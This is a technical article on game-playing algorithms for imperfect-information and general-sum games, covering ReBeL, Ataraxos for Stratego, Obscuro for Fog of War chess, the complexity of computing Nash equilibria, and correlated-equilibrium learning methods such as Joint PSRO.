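In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium policy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If player one moves first, face down, each of their moves earns 0 on average in equilibrium. A program that searches one move ahead therefore values all three resulting positions at 0 and cannot find the right mixture.

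Those zeros are also correct only while player one keeps to the mixture, because a position's value depends on how often the player would have made the other moves. If player one always picks rock, player two answers with paper, and the position after rock is worth −1. If player one picks each move a third of the time, player two's best response is rock, and the positions after rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2.

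Assuming a fixed policy for the opponent does not solve the problem. The earlier version of matching pennies pays player one 2 points for two tails, 1 for two heads and nothing otherwise. Suppose player two has already chosen in secret, and player one's search assumes the equilibrium, in which player two picks heads with probability 2/3. Heads then earns 2/3 × 1 and tails earns 1/3 × 2, so every policy has the same expected payoff and the search may return "always tails". If player two notices, they will always choose heads, and player one will win nothing. Kubicek and colleagues call this kind of search unsafe because the policy it returns can be far more exploitable than the blueprint.

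### Gadget games

A gadget game makes the search safe by letting the opponent opt out. Where the search begins, the opponent can either play on or take a fixed payoff equal to the most they could have won from there against the blueprint. The searching player then gains nothing from a policy that improves results against one hidden card by giving up more against another. In two-player zero-sum games, an exact solution of the gadget game is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

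Suppose the blueprint in the same matching pennies game picks heads half the time. Player two then loses an average of 0.5 points by choosing heads and 1 point by choosing tails, so these are the fixed payoffs. Player two would do better than before with tails if player one picked heads more often, and with heads if player one picked heads less often, so the gadget game's only solution is the blueprint. The equilibrium would guarantee player one 2/3 of a point instead of 1/2. Larger games usually leave room for improvement, and in poker, gadget games have often produced better policies than the blueprint.

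### Public belief states

A gadget game still needs values for later positions if the search stops before the end of the game. These values are well defined if the description of a position includes what each player could be holding. The public state is everything that all players have seen, such as the bets and community cards in poker. A public belief state adds, for each player, the probability of every information state they could be in, given the public events and both players' policies.

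In Kuhn poker, when player one passes on the first move, the probabilities of each player's cards and the expected result depend on which equilibrium they are playing. In the equilibrium with α = 1/3, player one always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. After a pass, player one therefore holds the jack with probability 0.4 or the queen with probability 0.6, and player two holds the jack, queen or king with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If both continue with equilibrium play, player one loses an average of 0.6 chips. In the equilibrium with α = 0, player one never bets first, so all cards remain equally likely after a pass, and player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip.

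*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why a neural network must receive the beliefs about both players. If the network receives only the public history, the value it is trained to learn does not exist. A network that receives a player's private card evaluates a position that the opponent cannot respond to, because the opponent does not know the card.

Brown and colleagues explain why this works by adding a referee to the game. Each player has one of 52 cards, which only the referee sees. On each turn, the player announces 156 probabilities, for folding, calling and raising with each possible card. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card from the announcement and the action. This game is strategically equivalent to the original, but neither player knows anything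 the other doesn't, so in principle a program can search it like chess. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

### ReBeL

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by combining self-play with search. It cannot be applied directly to the referee's game, in which players announce the probability of each action for every possible hand, because there are infinitely many possible announcements. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built on AlphaZero's approach, searches with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead.

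During training, ReBeL starts from the public belief state at the beginning of the game, builds a subgame that reaches only a few actions ahead, and runs many iterations of CFR on it. Each iteration changes the players' policies and therefore the beliefs at the end of the subgame, so the value network makes new estimates every time. When the search finishes, its results at the starting position become training examples for the value network, and its policy can train a second network that gives later searches a better starting point. The program then picks a position at the end of the subgame and repeats the search from there.

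ReBeL's value network outputs one number for each possible private hand of each player, because CFR computes regrets separately for each hand. Brown and colleagues proved that these numbers also give the rate at which the value of the whole belief state changes as one hand becomes more likely. DeepStack had used a similar network trained on randomly generated beliefs, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random. DeepStack needed expert poker knowledge to make the random situations realistic, whereas ReBeL learns from beliefs that arise in its own games.

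In a real match, ReBeL does not know its opponent's policy, so it runs the same search as in training, stops at a random iteration and plays that iteration's policy. Like the random draw of a network in Single Deep CFR, this amounts to playing the average policy. Brown and colleagues proved that this approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game as the number of CFR iterations grows, provided the value network is accurate. Errors in the network leave a gap that more iterations cannot close. In games without hidden information, ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero.

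In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It also beat Slumbot, which VRPO later played, by 45 mbb/g. In Liar's Dice, it came close to an equilibrium.

### Student of Games and Gravel

Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, also learns values for public belief states through self-play. It runs CFR on a search tree that it grows towards promising lines of play, as chess programs do, rather than to a fixed depth. It uses gadget games for safety. The same algorithm played chess and Go at a strong level, beat Slumbot in poker and defeated the best previous program in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player who moves mostly out of sight.

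ReBeL cannot safely start a new search partway through a subgame it has already solved, and its policy exists only as a random choice among CFR iterations. Gadget games are complicated, and with them a slight change in values can make the solution jump abruptly. Gravel, a 2026 method, gets its safety from regularization instead, can start a search anywhere in the game, and outputs its policy directly. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it did significantly better against Slumbot than ReBeL and Student of Games did, with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget.

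### Why the cost grows with hidden information

A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible private hands. In the two-player game, a public belief state therefore contains up to 2,652 probabilities. A search must work out what to do with every hand, including those the program does not hold, which is practical in poker.

In Stratego, each player can arrange the 40 pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. (The figure of 10^66 in the DeepNash paper is for both players' arrangements combined.) No program can store a probability for each arrangement, let alone compute a policy for each one. The number of possible arrangements falls as battles reveal pieces, but almost everything is hidden during the early moves.

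In other games, even less information is public. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), Sokota, Farina and colleagues point out that if the only public fact is how much time has passed, a public-belief search must consider every decision that either player could be facing at that moment. If nothing is public, it must solve the whole game, which defeats the purpose of search. Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe are close to this extreme.

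### Search as one more learning update

Policy gradient training improves a policy in many small steps. Sokota and colleagues propose using search to carry out the next step for the current position alone, instead of solving a subgame. They call a search and a learning algorithm update-equivalent if the search plays exactly what the algorithm would play after one more update from the blueprint.

Before a move, the program samples hidden states that fit everything the player has seen, in proportion to their probability under the blueprint. For each legal action, it continues the game from these states, with both sides following the blueprint, and averages the results. It then applies the update rule once to the blueprint's probabilities at this position. The rock-paper-scissors problem does not arise because the blueprint fixes how both players behave, so the averages are well defined. The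 program also uses all its computation on the information state it is actually in.

If the update rule always picks the action with the highest average, the result is Monte Carlo search, which Tesauro and Galperin used for backgammon in 1996. In a game with hidden information, repeating this update leads to the same cycling as plain self-play. Magnetic mirror descent prevents this with its magnet, so Sokota and colleagues use it for games between opponents.

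For fully cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small step without a magnet never makes the team worse. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, search using this step matched or beat the best public-belief methods with about one-hundredth of the search time. For games with opponents, the evidence is experimental. Sokota and colleagues repeated the updates of three more elaborate variants on small games, and all three approached the regularized equilibrium. Search with magnetic mirror descent also significantly improved play in abrupt Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, where public-belief search is almost useless.

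### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Ataraxos applies this search to Stratego (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It uses a setup network that arranges the pieces one at a time before the game, a move network that chooses moves and predicts the result, and a belief network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

The first two learn together through self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. In each training round, 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processors each run 1,536 games for 202 moves, which yields about 5 million positions. The program then trains the move network on at most a quarter of the moves, those with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, as the Generals.io program does. Without this filter, training rounds took about 2.5 times longer and the program learned less from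 each game. The setup network learns from the results of the games that began with its arrangements. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the setup network with random arrangements, the move network improved much less, partly because it learned the wrong expectations about where opponents put their pieces.

The training loss resembles PPO's, with one added penalty for moving away from the policy that played the games and another for moving away from a reference policy called the magnet. The magnet picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The strength of the magnet penalty in round n is 0.05/n^0.3, which falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.006 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 when training ends after about 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, stays at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then falls to a twentieth of that by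 round 35,000.

Strong regularization keeps large updates stable but makes the policy imprecise, so reducing regularization and update size together allows fast progress at first and continued progress later. Sokota and colleagues found that the program did not play as well as it could have if they weakened the regularization too slowly. If they weakened it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. DeepNash instead kept the regularization strength constant and changed the reference policy.

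After this training, Ataraxos played more games against itself to train the belief network. The belief network uses what one player can see to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one after another, so it can generate complete arrangements that fit the game so far. Training randomly switches off parts of the network, which helps it work better against people, whose play can look very different from the program's own.

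### One move by Ataraxos

Before each move, Ataraxos divides about 1,000 simulated games, or rollouts, equally among the legal moves. With 20 legal moves, it samples about 50 arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network and tries every move against each of them. Each rollout starts with the move being tested, and the move network then plays 39 more, alternating between the two sides. The network then estimates the value of the final position, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win, and the program averages these values for each legal move.

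The final step is one magnetic mirror descent update:

new policy ∝ [e^q × ρ^0.002 × (network policy)^0.02]^(1/0.022)

Here q is the average value of the move and ρ is the magnet's probability for it. Suppose the network plays move A with probability 0.7 and move B with probability 0.3, the magnet gives both the same probability, and their average values in the rollouts are 0.10 for A and 0.13 for B. The probability of A then falls to about 0.36. So a difference of 0.03, equal to 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, is enough to make the program prefer B, though it still plays both moves. Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, it would play B almost every time.

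The program can take a larger step during search than in training because the update affects only the current position and the estimates use far more computation. The table lists the speed and strength of several versions of the search.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search (1,000 rollouts, 40 moves) | 1.26 | 2,218 |
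| 200 rollouts, 10 moves | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search, beliefs based on random play | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Full search, no magnet | 1.26 | 2,174 |
| Full search, no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search gained 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the network alone. Most of the ratings for the search versions have margins of error of 15 to 50 points, so the benefit of the magnet is uncertain. However, search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy (last row) was clearly much worse than no search. It exploited quirks of its own move network that other opponents did not share.

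### Results against people

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and ranked first for over 600 weeks. Ataraxos played him 20 times over three weeks in the summer of 2025, winning 15 games, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program would not adapt and could look for weaknesses from game to game. If the games were independent and the players equal, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn about once in 3,900 matches. At the world championship from August 1 to 3, 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors and lost 2.

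*Nature* published the research on September 30, 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only 8 pieces. Without search, the networks won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom they beat with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the program won a second series against Niemeijer with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, although Niemeijer already knew its style from the first. If draws count as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. This fits the gain measured against other programs, but chance could easily produce such a difference in 50 games.

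The main training of Ataraxos, the Stratego program, took one week on 16 H100 processors, and its belief network took four days on 4 of them. Sokota and colleagues put the cost below $8,000 at 2025 prices. They estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based on one of its creators' recollection that the training lasted two to three months. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

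Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever the match required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The two programs' results against humans suggest that Ataraxos is much stronger. Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon in 2022 were far below the top level, since most strong players had left the site, and that they did not know they were playing a program. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, losing to Niemeijer and most of the other highest-ranked players it faced.

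Sokota and colleagues do not report Ataraxos's exploitability, or even a lower bound on it from an opponent trained to beat Ataraxos. Niemeijer's attempt is the closest substitute, but a person can explore only a few ideas in 20 games. The search does not guarantee low exploitability either. It samples the hidden pieces as if the opponent played like Ataraxos, so its estimates can be wrong against an opponent who plays differently.

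### Obscuro: search without common knowledge

Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, hides the opponent's pieces unless they stand on squares that the player's own pieces could move to. The players share almost no information, so a subgame built in the usual way contains an enormous number of positions, including some that both players know to be impossible. Suppose your bishop lets you see that a distant square is empty. Your opponent may not know where the bishop is, so they must consider that you might think the square is occupied. You must then allow for what they would do in that case, and the usual method follows this chain of reasoning to the end.

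*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Its search cuts short the chain of reasoning about what each player thinks the other considers possible, and covers only positions near those consistent with the program's own observations. Earlier versions of this search kept the policies at the edge of the subgame fixed at the blueprint, while Obscuro lets both players adapt throughout. In matches, Obscuro was significantly stronger than the best previous program and than human players, including the world's best.

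Obscuro solves a subgame instead of taking one update, so it can keep improving its policy when given more time. The disadvantage is that safety is harder to guarantee. The usual gadget-game guarantee applies to subgames that include every position consistent with public information, and it requires further constraints when the search leaves some of those positions out.

### Training during the game

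Kubicek and colleagues combine the two approaches by running policy gradient training from the current position for several seconds before each move. A belief network generates possible hidden states, and a temporary copy of the blueprint network trains by playing against itself from those states. For safety, they add a gadget game, in which the opponent can accept a fixed payoff instead of playing the subgame. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should accept it, so the program never has to list all the positions in the subgame.

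They also found a limit on how much a search without a gadget can change the policy. If the magnet stays fixed and has exploitability ε, the KL divergences of the two players' solutions from it sum to at most ε/α, where α is the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the limit is 0.05, so one player could move a 50–50 choice to at most about 65–35. This also limits exploitability, but only within the subgame the program solves. When the new policy is combined with the blueprint for the rest of the game, the result can be more exploitable than that limit.

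In Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, Kubicek and colleagues applied the search at every decision and measured the exact exploitability of the combined policy. All the methods improved weak blueprints, and the gadget version improved them most. With the strongest blueprints for Leduc and Goofspiel, the gadget version made play slightly more exploitable, even with more time. The researchers suggest that small errors built up across decisions because the training had not fully converged and relied on noisy estimates.

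In larger games, they could test the method only in matches against the blueprint, which received the same additional time for ordinary training. In Battleship on larger boards, with 10 or 30 seconds per decision, test-time training won over 80% of games, while a single Ataraxos-style update helped only a little. The blueprints had trained for only 72 hours on one processor and probably had more room for improvement than Ataraxos's, so this does not show that longer training during play would help in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues do name the single update as a limit of their search, since more computing time makes its estimates more accurate but does not allow a second update.

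The temporary network must return to the blueprint after every game. When Kubicek and colleagues kept the changes, improving play in one part of the game made it worse in others.

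## What can be guaranteed in general-sum games

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections hold for two-player zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, payoffs need not add up to zero, so the players' interests may partly agree. A third player causes similar problems even if all payoffs add up to zero, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no decisions and receives whatever balances the other two payoffs. John Nash proved in 1950 that all finite games have equilibria, but outside the two-player zero-sum case equilibria are harder to find, and playing one protects a player much less.

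### Equilibria that do not fit together

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, A and B. If both choose A, player one gets 2 points and player two gets 1. If both choose B, player one gets 1 and player two gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Player one chooses A | Player two chooses A | Player one's payoff | Player two's payoff |
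|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | always | always | 2 | 1 |
| Both B | never | never | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and pairing policies from different equilibria still gives an equilibrium. Here the values differ, and if player one follows the first equilibrium while player two follows the second, both get nothing. A learning program therefore has to find an equilibrium and also match the one the other player is using. This is the equilibrium selection problem. Suppose each training run settles on "both A" or "both B" with equal probability. Players trained together earn 1.5 points on average, but players from different runs earn 0.75. This is an extreme case of the joint-policy correlation that Lanctot and colleagues measured in laser tag.

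An equilibrium policy also no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff. If player one uses the mixed equilibrium policy and player two always chooses B, player one earns 1/3 of a point instead of 2/3. Choosing A a third of the time would guarantee player one 2/3 against any opponent, but that policy is not part of any equilibrium.

The same thing happens in zero-sum games with three players. Suppose each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others pays each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two of them always choose heads, the third player, still choosing at random, loses 2 points half the time, an average of 1 point per game, in every seat. This can happen without the other two cooperating, as long as they have the same habit.

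Researchers can still measure how much each player would gain by deviating, and the sum of these gains is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. But this sum no longer limits how much a player can lose when the other players change their policies.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. For general payoffs, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng showed soon afterwards that this is true even with two players.

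PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard problem, EndOfALine, has 2^m points, some joined into lines. One small program computes the next point on a line, and another computes the previous point. The first point has a next point but no previous one, so it starts a line, which must end somewhere because the number of points is finite. The task is to find the end of that line or an end of another. With m = 100, following the line could take about 10^30 steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

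Finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player general-sum games is PPAD-complete, which means it is in the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. If a self-play method quickly reached a Nash equilibrium in every such game, it could also be used to solve EndOfALine quickly. That would be surprising, although nobody has proved it impossible.

An approximate equilibrium may not be easier to find. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), the proof by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou covers errors that are exponentially small in the size of the game, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result to errors that are only polynomially small. For a fixed error, such as 1% of the payoff range, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a faster algorithm for two-player games. It uses the fact that a small random sample of the actions in an equilibrium, played with equal probability,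 is close to an equilibrium. The sample size is proportional to ln n, where n is the number of actions per player, so the algorithm can check every possible sample in about n^(log n) steps. This is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. With 1,000 actions, n^(ln n) is about 5 × 10^20.

Finding an approximate equilibrium of an n-player game can require looking up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with n. Rubinstein (2016) proved this in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, without relying on any unproved assumption.

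### Which bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds for approximate equilibria relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of the new algorithm's running time as proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, found by a Claude model.

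PPAD-completeness does not depend on ETH, because it only compares the difficulty of two problems. The refutation of ETH does affect more specific bounds. Researchers had used ETH to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff in a two-player game takes about n^(log n) steps, and that bound is no longer proven. But the same argument still shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for the equilibrium problem would solve 3-SAT with n variables in roughly 2^(√n) steps, far faster than the new algorithm. The bound would hold almost unchanged under the weaker assumption that the exponent for 3-SAT must grow nearly as fast as n. Fortnow also points out that a result derived from ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

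Rubinstein's lower bound applies to finding any approximate equilibrium of a two-player game, whatever its total payoff. It nearly matches the running time of the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, and it assumes a different hypothesis, "ETH for PPAD", which concerns the EndOfALine problem. The new algorithm does not contradict this hypothesis, which ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent, because it saves less than a factor of √(log n) in the exponent. It would contradict a stricter version that counted these factors, because EndOfALine can be written as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size.

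*Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017), a short account of Rubinstein's work, explains that the usual proof technique did not apply because it needs a PPAD version of the PCP theorem, which did not exist. The PCP theorem concerns proofs that one can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, now includes "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

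None of this makes equilibria easier to compute in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

### What low regret still gives

In general-sum games, regret minimization still gives a guarantee, but it applies to the players' average joint play. Average joint play means picking one past round at random and having every player use their own policy from that round. If one player switched to a fixed policy while the others continued as before, that player's average gain would equal their average regret for that policy. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε on average by switching to a fixed policy.

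Joint play with this property is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes how this differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which the players randomize independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal can coordinate the players, and each must decide whether to ignore the signal before seeing it. In the zero-sum argument for CFR, the players can drop the signal only because the average payoff cancels, which it doesn't with general payoffs.

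Battle of the Sexes shows the difference. Suppose the players flip a shared coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails. Each earns 1.5 points on average. A player who ignores the coin and always chooses their favorite event matches the other player only half the time and earns 1 point on average, so the coordinated play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Two learners who alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B would produce the same average joint play, and neither would have regret.

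Each player's separate average policy is to choose A half the time. If both play these averages independently, they choose the same event only half the time and earn 0.75 each. Either player could earn 1 by switching to always choosing their favorite event. The separate averages are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though the learning worked correctly.

A coarse correlated equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table is also easy to compute directly with linear programming, because the equilibrium conditions are linear.

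### Dominated actions

A coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that no sensible player would take. Suppose rock-paper-scissors gives 1 point for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and each move also has a wasteful version that works the same way but loses an extra 0.1 points. A shared signal tells both players to make the same wasteful move, with each of the three equally likely, so they always tie and lose 0.1 points per game. A player who ignores the signal and always plays one ordinary move, such as rock, would win, lose and tie equally often, for an average loss of 1/3 of a point. Neither player can gain by switching to a fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both would do better by using the ordinary version of each move.

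The stricter concept of correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, rules this out. Each player sees their recommended action before deciding whether to follow it, so a player told to play wasteful rock would switch to ordinary rock and score 0.1 points more. The two concepts coincide when each player has only two actions, as in Battle of the Sexes, so the shared coin flip is a correlated equilibrium too.

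Regret matching avoids the wasteful moves for a different reason. Ordinary rock earns 0.1 points more than wasteful rock in every round, so after T rounds its regret is 0.1T higher. By the bound for regret matching, no regret in this game can exceed about 7.6√T, so after about 5,800 rounds the regret for wasteful rock must be negative. From then on, the player can choose wasteful rock only in rounds when no action has positive regret and the player picks at random. In such rounds, Deep CFR picks the action with the highest estimated advantage, which would avoid the waste there too if the estimates are accurate.

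Richard Gibson proved in 2013 that regret minimization eliminates strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. His result for CFR also covers actions that become dominated once other dominated actions are removed. This was among the first theoretical results on CFR in games with more than two players. Gibson also found that removing such actions was enough to win a mock tournament in a small poker game. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* gives a polynomial-time method for finding dominated actions before solving the game, with any number of players. But many bad policies contain no dominated actions, so the guarantee does not exclude them. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, neither choice is dominated.

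### Correlated equilibrium in games with several moves

In a game with several moves, the definition of correlated equilibrium depends on when players can reject the signal. CFR leads to the weakest version, the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium. Before the game, each player commits either to following a recommended policy they have not seen or to using a policy of their own throughout. This corresponds to CFR's guarantee, which compares past play with one fixed policy for the whole game.

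In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges proposed in 2008, players receive each recommendation when they reach the information state where it applies. A player who rejects a recommendation receives no further ones. The condition is stricter because players can use what they have learned during the game, including the recommendation itself, to decide whether to deviate.

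*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first learning rule that reaches this equilibrium with any number of players and general payoffs, without any player needing to know the others' payoffs. The rule minimizes a stronger kind of regret, called trigger regret. This is how much more a player would have earned by following their past policies until those policies called for a particular action at a particular information state, then switching to the best fixed plan from there on. If every player's average trigger regret approaches zero, average joint play approaches an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Like CFR's guarantee, this one applies to joint play, not to the players' separate average policies.

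### Learning rules that cannot always find a Nash equilibrium

PPAD-hardness suggests that no learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. Other results show that large classes of rules fail to reach one in some games, however long they run.

Hart and Mas-Colell published the best-known result in 2003. It concerns uncoupled rules, in which a player's changes in policy can depend on their own payoffs and on what everyone is playing, but not on the other players' payoffs. CFR and policy gradients in self-play are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds only to the current policies leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only three-player games with two actions each and a single equilibrium. In 2006, they showed that some uncoupled rules succeed if players can experiment at random and remember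 recent play. But such rules essentially search until they happen to find an equilibrium, which can take a very long time.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that every deterministic rule of this kind fails in some games, even if it knows all the payoffs. The set of all possible policies is a solid shape with no holes. If a continuous process pulls all of it stably into a target, the target cannot have a hole either. In the game they used, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, so no such process can have them as its target. Games like this are rare, because a small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For approximate equilibria with a small enough error, however, the impossibility holds for a range of games and persists when their payoffs change slightly.

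In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria form a convex set, which has no holes, so this obstacle does not arise. It can return when payoffs depend on the players' choices in a more complicated way, as they do on the parameters of a neural network. In such games, researchers often look for a local equilibrium, where no small change helps any player. Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, describes a simple zero-sum game whose local equilibria consist of a loop with six edges and one isolated point. No continuous deterministic rule that stays put at every local equilibrium can make the whole set stable and attract every starting point to it. The barrier remains if one changes the game slightly and accepts approximate local equilibria. The convergence proofs for tabular policies still hold, because payoffs there are linear in each player's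 sequence form, but zero-sum payoffs alone do not guarantee convergence in the space of network parameters.

### Games where separate averages still work

Some games with more than two players keep the useful properties. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a separate two-player game, but each player must use the same policy in all of their games. A player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. For example, three people might play rock-paper-scissors with each making one move that counts against both opponents.

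When each player's payoff is a sum over pairwise interactions and all players' payoffs always add up to zero, low regret brings the players' separate average policies close to a Nash equilibrium. Because payoffs are sums over pairs, a fixed policy earns the same against the others' past play as against their separate averages, even if their past play was correlated. Payoffs add up to zero both in past play and under the average policies, so the sum of the players' largest possible gains from deviating equals the sum of their average regrets. Cai, Candogan and colleagues also showed that linear programming can find equilibria of these games.

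In general-sum games, an equilibrium does not guarantee a particular payoff. Suppose one player must give 1 point to either of two others, who make no decisions. The giver loses 1 point either way, so every policy is an equilibrium, and each of the other players can earn anywhere from 0 to 1 point on average.

If polymatrix payoffs do not add up to zero, these properties no longer hold. Rubinstein's hardness proof for two-player games uses a polymatrix game as an intermediate step. Convergence is also easier to prove when all players share one payoff, because a change that helps one player helps them all. But learning can stop at a poor equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

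### Joint PSRO

PSRO can also aim for a correlated equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) introduced Joint PSRO, which computes one distribution over combinations of the players' policies instead of a separate mixture for each player. This lets the players' choices depend on one another.

In the coarse version, each player trains a best response to the other players' policies, drawn jointly from this distribution. In the Battle of the Sexes example, player one would train against a player two who chooses A half the time and B half the time. The other version of Joint PSRO is designed to find a correlated equilibrium, in which players see their recommendations before deciding whether to deviate. It trains a separate response for each policy the distribution may recommend, because a recommendation gives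 a player information about what the others will do. With exact best responses, Joint PSRO ends at an equilibrium of the full game for the same reason that double oracle does, though it too could need an enormous number of rounds.

A payoff table usually has many correlated equilibria, so the algorithm also needs a selection rule. Marris and colleagues propose choosing the one with the highest Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities and measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Finding this maximum is a standard optimization problem with a single solution. In Battle of the Sexes, the rule gives probability 5/17 to each good outcome, 9/34 to the mismatch in which both players go to their own favorite event, and 5/34 to the other mismatch. Each player then earns about 0.88 points, compared with 1.5 from the coin flip between the two good outcomes.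 A rule that maximizes total payoff would avoid the mismatches, but every mixture of the two good outcomes has the same total of 3 points, so that rule does not determine how the players split the total.

The experiments used three small games. In three-player Kuhn poker, several selection rules brought the policies to a coarse correlated equilibrium within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, two players must arrange a trade of items through messages, and all the rules that computed a true coarse correlated equilibrium reached the highest possible total payoff. In the third game, Sheriff, a smuggler can bribe an inspector. Marris and colleagues computed payoffs and best responses exactly, to separate the effect of the selection rule from learning errors, so they did not test how well Joint PSRO works when neural networks learn the responses, which is the setting it was designed for.

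### How fast learning converges in Markov games

The most precise convergence rates are for Markov games, which have several moves but no hidden information. All players see the current state and then move at the same time. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) shows that the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium after T iterations is at most proportional to (log T)/T. The best earlier bound was proportional to (log T)^5/T. After a million iterations, (log T)/T is about 0.00001 and (log T)^5/T is about 0.5.

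The algorithm treats each state as a one-move game and runs a regret-minimizing rule there. The payoffs of this game include the estimated value of the next state, so errors in later states affect earlier ones. The rule is optimistic, meaning it counts the latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. If every player uses it, their policies change slowly and the forecasts are accurate, so regret grows much more slowly than √T. The rule also learns more slowly when the regret for every action is far below zero.

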